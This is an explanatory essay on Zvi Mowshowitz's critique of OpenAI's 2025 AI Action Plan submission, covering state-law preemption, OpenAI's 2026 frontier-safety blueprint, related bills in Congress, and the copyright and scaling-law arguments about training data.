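# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's 2025 AI Action Plan submission

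## OpenAI's submission and Mowshowitz's reply

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, the second Trump administration's planned statement of AI policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied within days in *OpenAI #11*. He accused the company of using competition with China to justify freeing itself from state law and copyright limits. He also read the submission's tone as vice signalling, his term for deliberately showing an audience that one is willing to act badly. He liked several of the proposals. In a follow-up the next week, he agreed with one of OpenAI's defenders that the company had left out the most serious dangers of AI.

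### The request for information

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan for doing so.

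Two weeks later, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked the public for ideas, with a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages. According to the notice, the plan would strengthen American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. That wording favoured anyone who wanted fewer rules. But the suggested topics included risks, regulation and safety standards as well as chips, energy, intellectual property and export controls, so companies were also invited to write about dangers.

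The White House (2025) published the replies in April. NITRD, the federal research office that collected them, counts 10,068 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries (*Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*). The finished plan came out on 23 July 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils "AI Action Plan"* (2025).

### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI filed its submission on 13 March, signed by Christopher Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. The submission fills the permitted 15 pages with a five-page letter and ten pages of proposals in five parts. The letter opens with Trump's sentence about dominance. Lehane then describes a contest between American AI "built on democratic principles" and the AI of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which he says is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

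The first part concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI bills for companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government, especially relief from rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. It named one example, SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

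On export controls, OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries by how freely they could buy American AI chips. It proposed expanding the top tier to include countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and reserving the middle tier for those with a record of letting chips reach China. China and a few aligned states would remain barred from buying the chips, and the US government would coordinate bans in other countries on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips.

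On copyright, OpenAI argues that training a model on copyrighted work falls under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of such work without the owner's consent. It asked the government to press that view on other countries and to weigh in on American lawsuits where necessary.

Infrastructure takes up the longest list. Lehane endorses public investment funds, purchase guarantees and tax credits for data centres. He then proposes:

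- a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, fibre and gas pipelines
- the digitisation of government records that exist only on paper or in other analog form
- a "Compact for AI" among allies, to share capital and supply chains under common security standards
- "AI Economic Zones" with quicker permits
- training for electricians, construction managers and other trades that data centres depend on

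One further item sits oddly with the rest: a requirement that AI companies give "meaningful amounts of compute", meaning computing power, to public universities.

The last part is about the government as a customer. Lehane writes that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. He suggests a faster route with criteria such as American incorporation and a model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. OpenAI would have had little trouble meeting these criteria. He also wants quicker security clearances for AI labs and federal money for models trained on classified data.

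Little of this was new. In its announcement the same day, OpenAI (2025) presented the submission as an extension of the Economic Blueprint it had released in January. Lehane singles out copyright as the part where OpenAI had updated its position.

### Mowshowitz's two posts

Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, with a long weekly roundup and separate posts on larger subjects. *AI #108*, the roundup published between his two posts on OpenAI's submission, covers topics from chatbots racing through Wikipedia to a draft California report on frontier risks. It also has a regular section on people who fear, as he does, that AI will kill everyone. *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution, was his ninth appearance on the show, a record. He had already reviewed OpenAI's January blueprint in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*.

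Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's submission with one he had covered the week before, from Anthropic, the rival lab that makes Claude. He called Anthropic's submission a "least you can do" agenda that was careful in its details but much too quiet about existential risk, the chance that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. When the administration released its finished plan, he judged it good on substance in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, though he worried that its targeting of state regulation could become extreme.

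Most of *OpenAI #11* is an attack, but in a section headed "Relatively Reasonable Proposals" Mowshowitz goes through the infrastructure list more or less item by item. He supports the transmission act so long as it deals purely with approvals, because he thinks American permitting is badly broken. (Lehane says a transmission line takes ten years or more to complete.) Mowshowitz likes the economic zones for the same reason but rejects their tax incentives as a handout, because he thinks private firms will invest gladly once the government clears the way. Lehane partly supports this point by describing hundreds of billions of dollars "waiting to be invested", though he adds that newcomers find it harder to raise capital than the giants do. Mowshowitz makes an exception for chip factories, where he thinks the country will have to pay.

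Mowshowitz calls digitising government data a great idea, but asks whether anyone plans to hide the data from China, since a resource both sides can use would not help America's lead. Lehane suggests no such restriction. Mowshowitz says the allied compact is "vague but directionally seems good". He thinks retraining programmes don't work, but doesn't object to letting families spend education savings on them. He is puzzled by the university proposal, which he reads as a tax on AI companies, paid to universities, that makes no economic sense. He finds the concept of government adoption fine and the emphasis on public-private partnerships "telling".

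In the follow-up, Mowshowitz also compared OpenAI's submission with Google's. Google had likewise asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and for broad access to copyrighted material. He disliked both requests but classed Google's text as ordinary corporate lobbying. One difference he noted was that Google had not threatened defeat by China if it failed to get its way on copyright.

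### The race argument

That threat rests on a pattern of reasoning that OpenAI applies to state law and to copyright alike. Lehane never sets it out in steps, but they are easy to recover:

1. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. The American lead is narrow.
3. A given rule slows American developers.
4. Chinese developers escape the rule.
5. Losing the lead would be very bad.
6. So the rule should go.

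To support the second premise, Lehane cites DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had recently released a strong reasoning model called R1. He writes that DeepSeek shows the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He grants that R1 is at best on par with several American models, but this still fits the premise fairly well, because a model on par with several of them is unlikely to be far behind the best. OpenAI was not alone in citing DeepSeek. The subtitle of Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes tech platforms in general as using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies. The fifth premise relies on the contrast between democratic AI and AI under an authoritarian state.

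Only the third and fourth premises depend on which rule is in question, and the letter fills them in twice, in adjacent entries on a list of China's advantages. One entry is "regulatory arbitrage", which means profiting from a gap between two legal systems. Lehane argues that China gains when American states pass AI laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The other is "copyright arbitrage". Here he argues that China gains when democracies restrict training data or leave its status unclear, because Chinese labs are unlikely to respect the restrictions. Lehane is more confident about copyright. He writes that state laws "could" impose burdens that "may" hinder competitiveness, but that without fair use the race is "effectively over".

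As it stands the argument has a gap between the fifth line and the sixth. A rule presumably does some good, and somebody has to weigh that against the harm. Let Δp be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of losing the lead, L the badness of losing it, and B the benefit of the rule. On a simple cost-benefit view, the rule should go if

Δp × L > B.

The third and fourth premises together give a reason to think Δp is above zero, and the fifth implies that L is large. Neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz offers a figure for Δp. Lehane addresses B in the copyright case, where he says restrictions protect creators very little because Chinese labs will probably use the same works anyway. He doesn't say what the state bills might protect, though OpenAI may have meant its voluntary partnership to provide some of the same protection.

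Mowshowitz's general objection is that every industry would like to argue this way. Any requirement makes a company's life harder and helps its competitors, so any company can conclude that it should face no requirements at all. A steelmaker could make this argument against emission limits, and a drug company could make it against clinical trials. Both would be right that the rule burdens them and that some foreign competitor avoids it. Anyone who still wants to keep clinical trials has accepted that such a burden alone isn't enough reason to drop a rule.

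OpenAI could answer that AI is unlike steel because L is so much larger. This has some force, and Mowshowitz in particular can't reply that the stakes in AI are ordinary. But if the stakes are that high, B is also larger for any rule that concerns the safety of the models themselves. And if Δp is tiny, even a very large L isn't enough to make the argument work, unless one treats losing the lead as so bad that no benefit could outweigh the smallest added chance of it. That view would also rule out OpenAI's own university proposal, which Lehane included in the submission even though it would take computing power from American developers and not from Chinese ones.

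So the dispute is about the size of China's advantage. Mowshowitz says it is "true enough" that China can get around some restrictions that bind American companies, and that the advantage "could be critical if we do EU-style things", but he calls OpenAI's framing of the point worse than hyperbolic. In other words, he accepts the fourth premise for some rules, and accepts that a heavy enough set of rules would make Δp large, but denies that this justifies an objection to rules of every kind.

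This concession may cover more than Mowshowitz intended. Lehane claims that some of the pending state bills follow the European Union's regulation of AI. If he is right, those bills may fall under the case where Mowshowitz thinks China's advantage could be critical, but Mowshowitz doesn't say which ones he would include. SB 1047 fits that case poorly because it dealt with the safety of frontier models, whereas the EU's law covers uses of AI as different as hiring and policing.

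OpenAI's letter offers one rough way to estimate the size of the effect. Lehane states that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If a rule reduced a developer's resources by 5%, the loss would be log₁₀(1/0.95) ≈ 0.022, or about 2% of the gain from a tenfold increase in resources. This estimate favours Mowshowitz's position as long as the rule works like a modest tax. It is much less informative about a rule that delays a release by a year or forbids a product outright, and judging those would require reading the text of the law.

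He separately objects to the fourth premise. In *AI #108* he discusses reports that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek's staff to hand in their passports and was screening the company's investors, and he remarks how often China turns out to be doing what America supposedly can't do for fear of losing to China. The reports are decent evidence that Chinese developers face burdens of their own, but they don't show that those burdens include the safety rules and copyright limits at issue here. The premise stands for those unless someone shows that China enforces something similar.

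Others noticed this habit of argument, which was common well beyond OpenAI. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk he gave as policy director of the Future of Life Institute, Mark Brakel (2025) accused companies including DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of strategies such as exaggeration, by which he meant presenting regulation as surrender to China. The law and policy site Just Security compared major submissions and found concern about China's progress in nearly every one. It also found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for preemption, as OpenAI did. In the passage Just Security quotes, Google argues that fifty sets of rules would slow development and that frontier models are properly a federal matter. That argument does not depend on competition with China. Lehane makes a version of it when he complains of a "patchwork" of state regulations,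 so refuting the race argument would not by itself defeat the request for preemption.

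## Preemption of state laws and what OpenAI offered in return

In the submission, Lehane proposes that AI companies join a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government in exchange for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests AI models.

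Most of the page lists what companies would receive: a single "front door" to federal agencies, classified intelligence on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an easier route to government contracts, and protection for the information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

The companies would give less in return. They would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities and could test models on secure federal premises, all on a "purely voluntary and optional" basis. Lehane doesn't name any test that a company would have to pass or any consequence for a bad result.

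Mowshowitz gives one example of a state law that preemption would let OpenAI avoid, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The governor had already vetoed it, so there was no law to preempt. Mowshowitz was presumably using it to represent later bills of the same type.

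### Where the paraphrase outruns the text

Mowshowitz summarises the request much more harshly. He says OpenAI wants the federal government to impose no requirements on AI "whatsoever on any level", to stop the states from imposing any, and to ensure that existing regulations don't apply to it, including "exemption from all liability".

Mowshowitz is close to right about federal requirements for frontier safety, because a voluntary partnership places no duty on companies that decline to join. But Lehane never asks the government to rule out binding rules. One of the OpenAI principles his letter lists is that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be held accountable when they don't.

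The submission is inconsistent about how much state law OpenAI wants preempted. Its reference to relief from 781 bills suggests relief from all state AI regulation, since those bills cover matters as different as deepfakes and hiring. But the sentence requesting preemption covers only participating companies and mentions only rules on frontier model security. Mowshowitz took the broader wording, which Lehane did write, at face value. A footnote also refers to "existing or prospective state laws", so Mowshowitz has grounds for saying that OpenAI wanted to override rules already in force, though only state ones.

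Mowshowitz's phrase "all liability" is his biggest stretch. A liability protection can be full immunity, a cap on damages, or a defence for companies that followed a standard. Lehane doesn't say which he means, or whether someone harmed by a model could still sue for ordinary negligence under state law. Mowshowitz assumed the worst reading, though OpenAI is responsible for the ambiguity.

### Does the proposal make legal sense?

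Mowshowitz also says none of this makes sense "from a legal perspective". He calls the proposal completely incoherent because it goes halfway towards something radical and then pulls back. He doesn't name a specific legal defect, so his legal objection has to be inferred.

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the power Congress has given it. A White House policy plan cannot preempt state law, so the AI Action Plan could not have given OpenAI the preemption it wanted.

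If that was Mowshowitz's complaint, OpenAI had already addressed it. Lehane concedes in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". In light of that footnote, he was asking the administration to seek a statute, an ordinary request for a lobbyist.

Whether Congress could preempt state law only for companies that volunteer is less clear, but it has done something similar before. A U.S. bank that chooses a federal charter instead of a state one is exempt from state laws that significantly interfere with its federal powers. The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to OpenAI's idea. A company that sells anti-terrorism technology may submit its product to the Department of Homeland Security, and if the department approves it, federal law caps the company's liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack.

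In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't let Congress order states not to legislate. A preemptive statute has to regulate private parties by giving them duties or rights. A bare ban on state AI laws might fail that test. OpenAI's design looks safer, since it would give participating companies a federal right to build models on federal terms.

The proposal's weak point is its lack of detail about those terms. Federally chartered banks accept examiners who can inspect their books, fine them and remove their officers. A SAFETY Act applicant has to show that its product works and carry the insurance the department sets. Congress could lawfully ask for less, but Lehane doesn't say what counts as taking part, or what happens to a company's protection if it stops cooperating. "Incoherent" is too strong as a legal judgment, but it's fairer as a description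 of a draft that says what companies would get and not what they would have to do in return.

### Whether state laws help China

Lehane wanted relief on the grounds that China benefits when American states pass their own AI laws. But these laws don't exempt Chinese companies. California's later SB 53 covers developers based on the computing power used to train their models, regardless of nationality, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold. In principle, a large Chinese developer serving Californians would have to file the same reports as OpenAI.

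Lehane is right, however, that enforcement of that obligation is uneven. California's attorney general can easily recover a fine from a company with headquarters in San Francisco, but may have no practical way to collect one from a company in Hangzhou with no American assets. If the company has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, there is also no service to suspend. The state has more leverage over an app distributed through American app stores.

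It's much less clear that China gains a lot from this. A Chinese developer that ignores a state law saves the cost of complying, but publishing a safety plan and reporting serious accidents costs little for a company of OpenAI's size.

Taken alone, uneven enforcement is a reason to have fewer rules of any kind, but it gives little reason to prefer federal rules to state ones. A federal safety rule would also be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against DeepSeek, though the gap might be narrower because Washington has tools that states lack, such as sanctions and import bans.

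### The case for a single standard

Supporters of preemption have a better argument that doesn't depend on China. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. In it, the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and their control over zoning.

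The argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model and releases it everywhere, since training a separate one for California wouldn't be sensible. On this view, the strictest large state sets policy for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written sixteen months after the submission, adds that states lack the classified access and specialist staff to judge national security risks. This is a strong point, because a state agency is badly placed to find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

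All of this supports having a federal standard, but it supports removing state laws only if that standard exists and works. For most of 2025, the proposals before Congress would have removed state laws without putting much in their place.

### The moratorium, the Action Plan and the executive orders

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tried a softer version tied to federal broadband money. On 1 July, after a last attempt at compromise failed, senators voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, since some of the moratorium's backers voted to strike it once it had clearly lost. The vote is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI's trade would have passed, because the moratorium covered far more than frontier models and required nothing of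 AI companies in return.

The Action Plan came out three weeks later with no preemption or liability protection. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to look into whether state AI rules obstructed its work. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

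Much of the rest of the plan was close to what OpenAI had asked for. It had sections on faster permits for data centres, training for the trades that build them, government adoption of AI and exports of American AI to allies. It also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The White House also encouraged open-weight models and called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

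*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Trump declaring in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December after resistance from their own party (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the burdensome ones.

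Neither an executive order nor an action plan can preempt a state law. The task force would have to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already overrides the law. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

### Three state laws

States continued to legislate in the meantime, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The senator who wrote SB 1047 also wrote this law, but it leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days.

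New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Lehane notes that it also requires an independent party to verify developers' key disclosures.

These laws are similar enough to weaken the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier safety. A company that reports within 72 hours will usually have met the 15-day deadline too. OpenAI came to see the state laws as useful. In 2025 Lehane listed state AI laws among China's advantages, but in his July 2026 article he credits California, New York and Illinois with having "built democratic oversight into frontier AI deployment". He uses the term reverse federalism for a process in which states pass matching laws that add up to a de facto national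 standard, which Congress then adopts. He still warns against "policy creep" and says states should not make national security decisions.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI had set out the full scheme the month before in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It wants Congress to take the three state laws as a foundation and require frontier developers to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks and apply suitable safeguards
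- publish safety frameworks and transparency reports
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents
- secure the weights of unreleased models
- protect whistleblowers
- face enforceable consequences if they fail to comply

The severe risks include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI emphasizes recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and says it already sees early signs of this.

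CAISI would become a permanent institution with its own funding. Once it had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but OpenAI states that CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

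In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". States could still set policy on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

| | Submission, March 2025 | Blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Voluntary | Mandatory before release for the most capable models |
| Duties on developers | None specified | The seven requirements above |
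| Liability | "Liability protections" for participants | No "blanket safe harbors" |
| State law | Relief from 781 bills, with preemption on frontier model security | Preemption on frontier safety risks, alongside a federal framework |

This is a large change in fifteen months, and the politics had changed too. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. Trump administration officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months began to take them seriously. The day before OpenAI published the blueprint, the White House issued an executive order on AI security. OpenAI's position was to some extent changing along with Washington's, as it had in 2025.

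The mandatory evaluation may not constrain developers much. A developer could release a model that did badly, provided it published the results and explained itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of OpenAI's text for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. She also notes that there are no agreed methods yet for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Her main worry is that there could be a period with no working rules, because Congress can preempt state law in a sentence while the tests and auditors will take years to develop. OpenAI writes that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but the framework could be enacted long before it works.

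Anthropic published a different answer eight days later. Under its framework, as Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

### Mowshowitz's welcome and his five concerns

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz is surprisingly positive about the blueprint, given what he had written in 2025. He calls it "a highly reasonable document, well exceeding expectations". He thinks that accepting preemption in exchange for federal rules could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for someone who is trying not to die, if the details are good.

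Mowshowitz is not very bothered by the lack of a power to block a release. He finds a time-limited evaluation hard to object to, and argues that if the results were alarming enough, the national security agencies would step in and the labs would act accordingly, whatever the statute said. That seems plausible for a dramatic result, but it's less reassuring for an ambiguous one, since a developer with a launch date would have good reason to interpret the findings favorably. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, also approved, arguing that having a civilian agency run mostly unclassified tests is the way to keep testing from becoming a licensing system.

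Mowshowitz's five concerns are about the deal around the tests:

1. Penalties must be able to force compliance. He thinks million-dollar fines won't do, and that billion-dollar fines probably won't either on their own.
2. The federal government might not enforce the law, or might enforce it selectively.
3. The state laws are already weak compromises, and Congress would probably weaken them again.
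4. Preempting everything to do with frontier risk could leave states able to pass counterproductive AI laws but not the ones that matter, and Congress might never act again.
5. People might conclude that Congress had fixed frontier risk.

OpenAI's wording supports the fourth concern. It would preempt state laws based on the risk they address, so a state could not add a safeguard that Congress had left out. Mowshowitz would accept narrower preemption, in which Congress bars only state versions of the particular provisions it enacts, such as audits and published frameworks. That would address most of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws and still let states act on whatever Congress missed.

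Better drafting would help less with enforcement. Today three state governments can each act against a developer, but under a federal law that power might belong to one administration, which could choose not to use it. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998, but OpenAI doesn't propose this in its passage on accountability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, liked much of the blueprint but was, by Mowshowitz's account, extremely wary of giving up state law in exchange for it.

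Mowshowitz says he would be fine with the blueprint as OpenAI's position if the political action committees the company supports took the same position and the company gave up what he calls underhanded tactics.

### The bills in Congress

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower rules with a three-year preemption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lehane called the work a productive step forward. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

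Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its duties increase with the developer's size, and it keeps technical standards out of the statute, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Instead, the government would license independent organisations to assess whether each very large developer's safety framework is adequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it the most promising proposal to date because it can adapt as the technology changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was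 introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

Senators were discussing tougher legislation. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would override state AI laws, as OpenAI wanted, and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. OpenAI's blueprint had expressly withheld that power from CAISI.

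By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress. In early December 2026 the three state laws still stood, and Congress had passed no law to preempt them. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

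## Copyright, DeepSeek and the claim that the race would be over

Lehane presents OpenAI's copyright proposals under the slogan "freedom to learn". He defends fair use by arguing that a model extracts patterns from the works and makes something new "without eroding the commercial value" of the originals. He wants the government to defend this view abroad and in American lawsuits, and to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American firms. He also wants it to assess how much data those firms can get and to open up more of the data it holds or supports.

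None of these requests is for a new statute. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, read the submission as a call for a clear copyright exemption. One line of the letter supports this reading, since Lehane names the United States among the countries that don't clearly protect AI training by statute. But Lehane never asks Congress to add that protection.

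Mowshowitz calls the legal claim defensible, but he would prefer mandatory licensing that pays creators, similar to the system for music on radio. Internet and satellite stations in the US can play almost any released recording without asking, as long as they pay a rate that government-appointed judges set. A similar licence for AI would let developers use the text and give creators some money, though Congress would have to create it.

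Mowshowitz objects to one sentence, in which Lehane writes that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lack fair use. Mowshowitz calls this claim patently absurd because, he writes, "Everything is power laws."

### What a power law implies about lost data

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. The best-known example for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

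L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data.

The original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and got a better fit. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. The corrected version is:

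L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, which bring the loss to 1.974. Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2^0.3658, or about 1.29, which adds only 0.022 to the loss.

| Data lost | Loss | Increase | Equivalent computing budget |
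|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.974 | – | 100% |
| 20% | 1.980 | 0.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.996 | 1.1% | 48% |
| 90% | 2.073 | 5.0% | 6% |

The percentages in the third column look deceptively small because most of the loss is E, which no developer can remove. The last column therefore gives the share of Chinchilla's training budget that would reach the same loss if data were plentiful.

The choice of constants makes little difference. Hoffmann's unrounded figures give increases of 0.5%, 1.6% and 6.9%, and a refit to a different web dataset in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 0.3%, 1.1% and 4.8%. Applying the formula to today's much larger models is riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it.

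Mowshowitz is right about moderate losses. Losing a fifth of its data would hurt a lab about as much as losing a fifth of its training budget, which would be a minor setback. But losing 90% of its data would be like competing with a sixteenth of the budget, and if the American lead is as narrow as Lehane believes, that could be enough to erase the lead.

Lehane could have worked most of this out from the logarithmic rule in his letter. If data counts as a resource, losing half of it erases about 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase, and losing 90% erases all of that gain. He also writes that government data would be "particularly important" if copyright rules restricted training, which is strange advice if those restrictions would already have ended the race.

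### How much text is at stake

Mowshowitz writes of losing "some percentage" of data inputs. The best reply is that the percentage could be enormous. Most text on the web is under copyright, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) puts the openly licensed part at "a small fraction". *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens of open text in many languages, while recent models have trained on 14 to 36 trillion. A developer limited to that collection would have lost between 86% and 94% of its data, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

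The formula also treats all tokens as equally useful, but the most useful ones might be the first to be lost. Langlais and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on web crawling disproportionately affect high-quality sources.

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well language models perform when trained on open text. They collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, old books and code, and trained two models called Comma with seven billion parameters each. The table compares the model from the larger training run with other models on the same 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

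| Model | Training text | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | Openly licensed | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | Unlicensed | 2 trillion | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unlicensed | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

The open model is competitive with other models trained on the same amount of text. It does well on science and code but badly on everyday common sense, probably because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. A smaller experiment compared text quality by training identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the open text scored 40.8, against 43.7 for the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection.

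Open text is in short supply, so the two-trillion-token run repeated some sources up to 16 times, and Alibaba's Qwen3 is almost 14 points ahead. Qwen3 used much more computing power, which explains some of the gap, so Kandpal and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, nobody has trained a frontier model on open text alone. TinyComma, a newer small model described in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), also trails models trained on unlicensed text.

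Losing everything except open text is the extreme case. Lehane complains more specifically about the European Union, where copyright holders can opt out of AI training. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of respecting such opt-outs. They removed every site that blocked AI crawlers, which reduced their data by 8% of tokens, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the full and the reduced data. The average score on general knowledge was 42.5 with the full data and 42.8 without the blocked sites. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, it was 42.6. The researchers think the models learned the news from republished articles and other sources.

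The reduced data did noticeably hurt performance in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the good text. The models tested were also small and trained on 100 billion tokens, so they can't absorb much obscure knowledge, and losing the blocked sites might hurt a frontier model more. Still, the result is direct evidence against the idea that an opt-out rule would decide the race. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, has since applied opt-outs retroactively to its web data.

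A developer could also pay for data. The Dutch model GPT-NL, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), combines openly licensed text with content that its makers licensed specially. Under the mandatory licence that Mowshowitz favours, American labs would lose money but no data, and OpenAI's claim about the race would not apply. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying even low wages to the people who wrote the training text would cost billions of dollars. That would burden a start-up much more heavily than OpenAI.

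Mowshowitz also doubts that American labs have typically honoured such restrictions. If he is right, a stricter rule would reduce their data by less than it appears to, though this hardly helps OpenAI's case.

### Market harm and the courts

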